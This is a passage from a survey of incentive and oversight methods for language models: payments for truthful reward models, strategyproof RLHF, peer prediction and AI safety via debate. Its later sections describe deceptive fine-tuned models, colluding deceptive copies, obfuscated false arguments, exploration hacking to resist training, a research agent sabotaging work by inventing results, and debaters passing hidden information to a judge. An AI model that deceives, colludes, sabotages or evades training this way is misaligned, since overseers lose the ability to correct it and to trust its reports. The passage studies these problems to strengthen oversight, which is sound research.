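*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises the members' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, a group that values every response positively, but not all equally, can always gain by understating the value of the response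 it likes least.

The payment for group i is

W₋ᵢ(model trained without group i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with everyone)

where W₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the penalty. With these payments, honest reporting of both preferences and size is each group's best strategy, and no honest group loses by taking part. If measurement errors change each reward by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For common penalties, including KL, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

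The method requires an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can look for the best alternative among checkpoints saved during the main run, which needs no further training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments, meaning the provider owes a group money.

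They tested the payments with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour. A second test set the quality of summaries against their faithfulness. Without payments, a group gained by exaggerating its size or its difference from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case. The theory already guarantees that result when the provider chooses from a fixed list of models, as it did in these tests, so the gains from simple lies without payments are the more informative finding.

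The scheme suits customers who commission a model together. It is a poor fit for ordinary annotators, because developers pay them for their labels and can't realistically charge them. It also requires an objective that adds up the groups' benefits, so it doesn't work for a developer who wants to maximise the benefit of the worst-off group.

### Strategyproof rules without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for rules that work without payments. They first show that labellers can manipulate two published methods for learning from diverse preferences. Take their example with two labellers, and suppose one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Response a scores 1/2 on both qualities, and response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, a has the higher total value, 1 against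 3/4. If the labeller who wants detail pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail, a's total drops to 1/2 and b wins. That labeller's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other's falls to zero. In the worst case, a single labeller who exaggerates like this can destroy almost all the benefit to the group.

However, no strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited data. With 100 labellers, the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof treats the problem as an election. By a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Such a rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with the fixed voter or when both options are poor.

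To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose five labellers put weights of 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 on detail. The median is 3, and the labeller whose weight is 9 can claim 900 without changing it. Because the weights are estimates, the method then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

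With n comparisons per labeller and d features, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover every policy that a lie could bring about. If labellers are honest, the loss in average benefit is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the left term but increases the right one. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the right term the same.

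The added assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, within limits. This is doubtful for text, where more detail usually means greater length. The method also needs the median weight to be close to the average when there are many labellers, but the two can differ when a minority cares a great deal about a feature. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and 40% put −5 on it, the average is −1.4 but the median is 1.

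A lottery is exactly strategyproof. The system picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so nobody gains by misstating their favourite. In the running example, it would answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, in line with the groups' first choices. But it never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if everyone likes it.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such lotteries for models that choose between two options. They prove that a single model can match the lottery's average benefit for every person, exactly or as closely as desired. In the worst case, the lottery loses nearly all the achievable benefit, because a large majority with weak preferences outvotes a few people with very strong ones. The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices about kidney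 allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if labellers always choose the option they prefer and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. This is consistent with the running example because the two cases differ in what happens after the reward model is fitted. Their model chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned from the labels. The reward-maximising policy in the running example picks the answer with the highest score, which gives labellers an incentive to push a rival answer's score down.

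### Does strategic labelling happen?

None of these studies found annotators misreporting on purpose. Sun and colleagues simulated the false reports, while the other two teams analysed them mathematically. Researchers have, however, observed unreliability in preference data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Payments can't fix this, because an incentive to report preferences doesn't help people who have no settled preference.

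The closest evidence of strategic behaviour comes from the neighbouring field of strategic classification. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, who paid people if an app classified them as high earners. People who could see the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied widely. Those who knew less about the formula often changed the wrong things.

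Manipulating the reward model in the running example would be harder still. It would take 5% to 20% of annotators, and they would need to know roughly how everyone else will vote. Hired annotators who work separately are unlikely to manage that. A more plausible threat is an organised group that supplies much of a model's feedback, or a customer with a large stake in the result.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

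A developer who doesn't know the truth may also want honest judgements of fact, such as whether a model's answer is correct. The developer can compare each rater's reports with those of other raters, but paying for agreement is a mistake. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each earns 1 per question when they agree. The correct answer is yes for half the questions, each rater is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so each earns 0.68 per question on average. They could each earn 1 per question by always saying yes, because they would always agree.

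A better payment subtracts how often one rater's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Always saying yes then earns nothing:

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across different questions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, one always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
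| Both report the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both say yes to long answers only (half of all answers) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction can't prevent the problems in the last two rows. Raters who both reverse their reports earn as much as honest ones, and raters who both judge by length earn far more. This is because the payment rewards any information the raters share about a particular question, whether or not it concerns the truth.

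### Peer elicitation games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a related payment in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three other models, the discriminators, label each answer as correct or incorrect. For each pair of discriminators, the method counts the four possible combinations of labels and calculates

(both say correct) × (both say incorrect) − (only the first says correct) × (only the second says correct)

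This is the determinant of a two-by-two table. If the table holds shares instead of counts, the honest raters above get 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, which is half their payment of 0.18, and raters who always say yes get zero. The method calculates the determinant on two separate sets of questions and multiplies the results, so that the average payment is never negative.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty earns a discriminator at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other discriminators do. The proof assumes that the questions are similar, that each discriminator uses the same strategy on every question, and that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. It also assumes that each report depends only on the discriminator's own judgement, so it does not cover reports based on length.

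The discriminators then adjust the probabilities of their labels over ten rounds, using the same kind of multiplicative update as in self-play. The models' weights do not change. The discriminators' majority verdict serves as feedback for the generator. The experiments used multiple-choice tests in science (ARC and GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). All columns except the first show the accuracy of a majority vote.

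| Test | Best discriminator alone, before the game | Discriminators before the game | Game that rewards agreement | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

On every test, peer elicitation beat the game that rewards agreement. Much of the improvement came from the two weaker discriminators catching up with the strongest. Compared with the strongest discriminator alone, the gain was about four points on ARC-Challenge and eight on MMLU. Every figure in the last row is below 25%, the score expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions.

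### Scoring models by how well they predict one another

Yes-or-no labels can't capture a long written answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score whole answers by peer prediction. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read gets

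log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for the other from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero, and one that lowers it scores below zero. The method averages the scores over all pairs. The expert doesn't need to be able to produce the right answer, so a small model can fill the role.

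Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is guaranteed to be best only when the others are honest too. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

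To test peer prediction as a training signal, researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

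The method also helped detect deception by models that hadn't trained on the scores. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and gets a lower score.

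A stronger expert can be a worse choice. With a 0.5B expert, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19, compared with −0.02 for a 0.5B judge. With a 7B expert it was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a 7B judge. Expert size isn't a reliable guide across other models. A 360M expert scored the honest version of Qwen2.5-3B above the deceptive one on 80% of questions, but a 3B expert did so for Qwen2.5-7B on only 44%.

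How well average scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

### Collusion and shared errors

In one test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7B expert, honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 360M expert, the scores usually still favoured honesty, although they were mixed when three copies were deceptive. The theorems cover a participant that deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

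Models can produce the same effect without coordinating. If they learned a misconception from the same training data, each model's honest report can help predict the others' mistakes. Chen and colleagues justify their assumption of independent errors by running the discriminators separately, but separate runs don't remove errors the models share. Two of their three discriminators belong to the Qwen family, and one of those is the same model as the generator.

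Participants from different model families reduce this risk. Qiu and colleagues found similar results with honest and deceptive versions of three models, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. They also recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. Mixing such questions into later rounds would help to show whether high scores still go to correct answers, something agreement among the models can't establish.

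## Debate: the rules and what they are meant to guarantee

Debate gives each model a reason to expose the other's errors, whereas peer prediction can reward errors that models share. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even to check, alone.

### The rules

Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance by deciding which model said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning. After training, a developer can use the opening answers without running the debate.

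In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows only one branch of it, so the debaters never list everything that matters about the two places. If both models make their strongest move at every turn, the winner on that branch is the side that the whole tree supports. Two unusual rules follow. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, and a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, however many the opponent has made.

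Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. If the claim is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Some researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish these methods from judged debate, because only judged debate is meant to help a weaker judge supervise stronger models. They study a variant in which one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The two models can win or lose together, so this variant is not zero-sum.

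### Settling a long calculation by checking one step

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In each round Alice splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half, and Bob says which count is false.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
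| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that the counts add up and that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so if Alice's total is false, Bob can always point to a false half. If Alice gives the correct total and correct counts, Bob has no winning move. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

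In another version, called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of the calculation at the start. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

### The complexity result and its assumptions

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer the problems in the class P unaided, and those in NP if a model supplies a solution to check. Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets the judge answer the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves.

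The proof uses a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, H is the judge's rule, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula is true if Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from Bob, Alice has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. Alice can always find a winning statement if the answer to the question is yes, and Bob can always find a winning reply if it is no.

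The theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Even an honest player may need an enormous amount of computation. For example, to defend a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, Alice must know the count for every range that Bob might dispute.

The halving method also requires each step to have a definite result. If a simulation includes chance events, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that are plausible one at a time but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues regard the complexity results as analogies, because they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

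### Reducing the honest player's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. The rules also cover calculations with random steps. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out this version:

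1. Alice states the probability that the next step produces a 1 and not a 0.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together determine the result, so neither player can choose it.
3. Bob either accepts Alice's probability or objects to it.
4. If Bob objects, the judge samples that step many times. Alice loses if the stated probability is too far from the observed frequency, and otherwise wins.
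5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The judge examines at most one step, but may have to examine it a very large number of times. The proof uses 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, where K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. With K = 1, that is at least about 20 million samples, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how much human time a real debate would take.

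Alice also has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works before the review begins. Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute. But it relies on Bob to find the false part at every turn.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 necessary steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither player can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but he still has to name a step, and a random choice misses the flaw 99 times out of 100. Alice can therefore win with a false argument. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it had come up in debates between people.

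In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example of a false argument whose flaw neither player can find. It uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and a widely used form of encryption depends on how hard they are to find. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both players can run the fast test, so they know that one of her claims about the ranges is false, but neither can find out which one in a reasonable time.

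Further splitting lowers Bob's chance of finding the flaw. If Alice splits the disputed claim into 100 subclaims in each of three successive rounds, Bob, choosing at random, reaches the flaw in one debate in a million.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

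1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and a trusted program draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches Alice's answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
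4. The program draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim from step 2 would then be true. This result determines the payoff for the round.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it is now the one in dispute, and the players return to step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the draw.

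In each round Alice receives

w × a × (result − p)

and Bob receives the negative of this. Here p is Bob's probability for the claim in dispute, and the result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The number a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if Alice called it too high, and 0 otherwise. The weight w grows from round to round and reaches 1 at the last level.

In the obfuscated argument with 100 steps, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and considers each step equally likely to be the wrong one, so each has a 99% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent because every combination that the program can draw contains a wrong step, so the conclusion always comes out false and Alice earns nothing. Alice then picks a step and claims that 99% is too low. This earns 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Admitting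 that the conclusion is false would have earned Alice the reward in step 1.

### Why the argument must be stable

The same uncertainty can hurt Alice when she is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, but Bob gives the conclusion only a 20% chance of being true. Bob can justify this by claiming an 80% chance that one step is wrong, without saying which, so that each step has a 99.2% chance of being correct. Whichever step Alice picks, Bob is off by only 0.8 percentage points, and Alice gets almost no reward for being right.

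Bob can't do this if the conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence and can survive a few errors. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those would have to be flawed to reverse the majority. To justify giving the conclusion a 20% chance, Bob must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points on some study, and Alice can choose that one.

Stability makes this difference precise. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. ρ is about 4 for the 66 studies and 100 for the 100 necessary steps. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

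The weight w is multiplied by ρ in each round. Bob may keep up false estimates for a while, but they eventually conflict with his later estimates or with the judge. Because the payoffs grow, Alice's gain at that point exceeds any earlier losses.

Let d be the number of times the players split a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. They also prove that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with a comparable amount of computation, who limits Alice's average payoff to about

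(share of questions that Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

Alice therefore does better by being honest than by lying. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that stable and answerable arguments exist for nearly all of them.

"Comparable" allows for a large factor, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. Ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find one.

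Stability matters only for accepting true arguments. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether it is true or false. The stability requirement excludes many long mathematical proofs, because every step in them is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

### A simpler protocol for the same problems

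*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

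If Alice counts 66 of the 99 studies in favour and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Picking one of the 66 at random finds a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. If Alice counts only 50 in favour, one error would reverse the result, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. With five levels and a ρ of 4, a single debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, and about 1,000 debates give a 63% chance of exposing it at least once. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every branch of the tree would take more than nine billion checks.

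In Li and colleagues' method, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. The guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions, and its Bob has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. If Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements, they need about ρ^d of them.

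### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a much lower number under different assumptions. The paper defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict.

The paper's main method is cross-examination, in which each step is a single elementary operation. The judge reads which operation Bob named, its two inputs and Alice's result. Naming one of s operations takes log₂ s bits, and the inputs and result add three, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits under any method. The paper's example of about 20 queries for a million-bit question corresponds to this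 lower limit, and a long calculation can require more.

The two 2026 results differ because they make different assumptions about what Bob can do. Cross-examination assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the wrong operation. Li and colleagues allow for the possibility that he can't, in which case someone has to search for the error by sampling. How much human effort real debates need therefore depends on how often the debaters can locate the errors.

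### From the theorem to a trained model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by inventing results. The developer has to defend four claims:

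1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim is uncertain for the same reasons that self-play on preferences was. If payoffs stop improving, that shows only that training has settled somewhere. Irving and colleagues describe how debate could go in circles. Both models could become honest and lose the ability to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win.

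A capable model could also deliberately keep training from reaching the equilibrium. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to see. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's payoff hardly falls, Bob probably had few untried arguments left. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking and call this "a major gap".

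The second claim needs a judge without serious systematic errors. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but training rewards a debater for exploiting any mistake that the judge makes consistently. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. In practice, the judge may be a model trained to imitate people, which adds more errors.

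According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge must be reliable even on the claims it judges worst, not just on average, because a debater can steer towards those claims. A diverse jury may help, but a majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the jurors share. If nine jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine hold the same false belief about a question, their majority verdict is as wrong as a single juror's.

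The structure of an argument can also cause errors. An expert may know something from long experience and be unable to break it down into subclaims. Alice might also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense elsewhere, so that each part looks true but the whole is false. Cross-examination can expose this change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues also have no evidence yet that the arguments that matter in AI research are stable.

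The last two claims limit where the argument applies. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre that the developer regularly resets, and its final paper must pass several separate debates. Settings where one error could be disastrous would need a different argument. Even a correct verdict leaves some risk. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can convey other information to the judge through its choice among winning arguments.

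Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify a finished system, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

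## Debate: when it has helped a judge

The theorems about debate assume a judge who makes no systematic mistakes, so only experiments can show whether debate helps a real one. Researchers give a judge questions with known answers and compare its accuracy with and without a debate. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer. The judge's accuracy with no help matters just as much, because a debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than it would be alone.

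### Hidden texts and visible problems

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
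|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and choosing the best. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

A verified quotation is evidence that even a weak judge can use. Debate's benefit is less clear when the judge already has all the information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without hidden information on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. When a text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant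 gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In a more realistic version, the model chose which answer to defend. Consultants then persuaded the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

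### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues returned to problems that the judge can see in full, using much newer models. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In their proposer-critic variant of debate, a weaker judge labels the proposed answer correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer, so no model has to argue for an answer it would itself label incorrect.

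The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38%. The table combines the original results with scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the same project. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking, first with consultancy and then with debate.

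| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62% | 62% | 76% | 77% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 72% | 77% | 90% | 91% | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66% | 69% | 85% | 83% | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 79% | 78% | 77% | 79% | 82%, 31% |
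| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 73% | 74% | 75% | 74% | 67%, 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three pairs and made no measurable difference on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, consultancy worked better on the larger Qwen pair, which cut debate's gain there to 7 points. On the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points, without noticeably raising the share of right answers they rejected. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

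Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain, one of which is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The debaters found checking easier than solving in all five pairs, so that alone is not enough for a gain.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. When the transcript included a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 82% without one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence.

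A single critique was enough to produce the whole gain. On the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second independent consultant didn't eliminate debate's advantage on the code tasks, so that advantage doesn't come simply from using more computation.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held for three pairs and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of general ability. The critic and judge also always came from the same developer, so they may miss the same errors.

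The later account also gives reason to doubt how much the judges check the critic's decisions. The judge in the larger Qwen pair labelled about 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge approving whatever a better critic decides. The critic's accuracy may therefore matter more than the quality of the argument.

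The tests also covered competition mathematics, which brought the count to five gains for debate over consultancy in eight combinations of models and task. But consultancy made the judges worse at mathematics. The gpt-oss judge scored 68% after consultancy, and 75% both after debate and when it saw only the answer. Of the three pairs tested on mathematics, only the larger Qwen pair did clearly better with debate than with either consultancy or the answer alone, scoring 69% with debate and 64% with the answer alone.

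One reader objected that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions. Measured by plain accuracy, the five gains shrink to between 2.5 and 10.9 points, but all remain statistically significant.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few participants would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Every participant chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy session by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

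Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain with debate is statistically significant, but if that group's low starting score was partly bad luck, some of the gain would have happened without a debate, because people who guess at random average 50% on a second try whatever they scored on the first. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that chance could produce with roughly 100 people in each of the study's five conditions.

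People who were very confident in their verdicts were more often correct. In the pooled data, 61% of verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 75% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Those people made up 28% of the sample.

Combining verdicts also helped. When the researchers grouped participants and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that discussed the question after the debate did not improve further.

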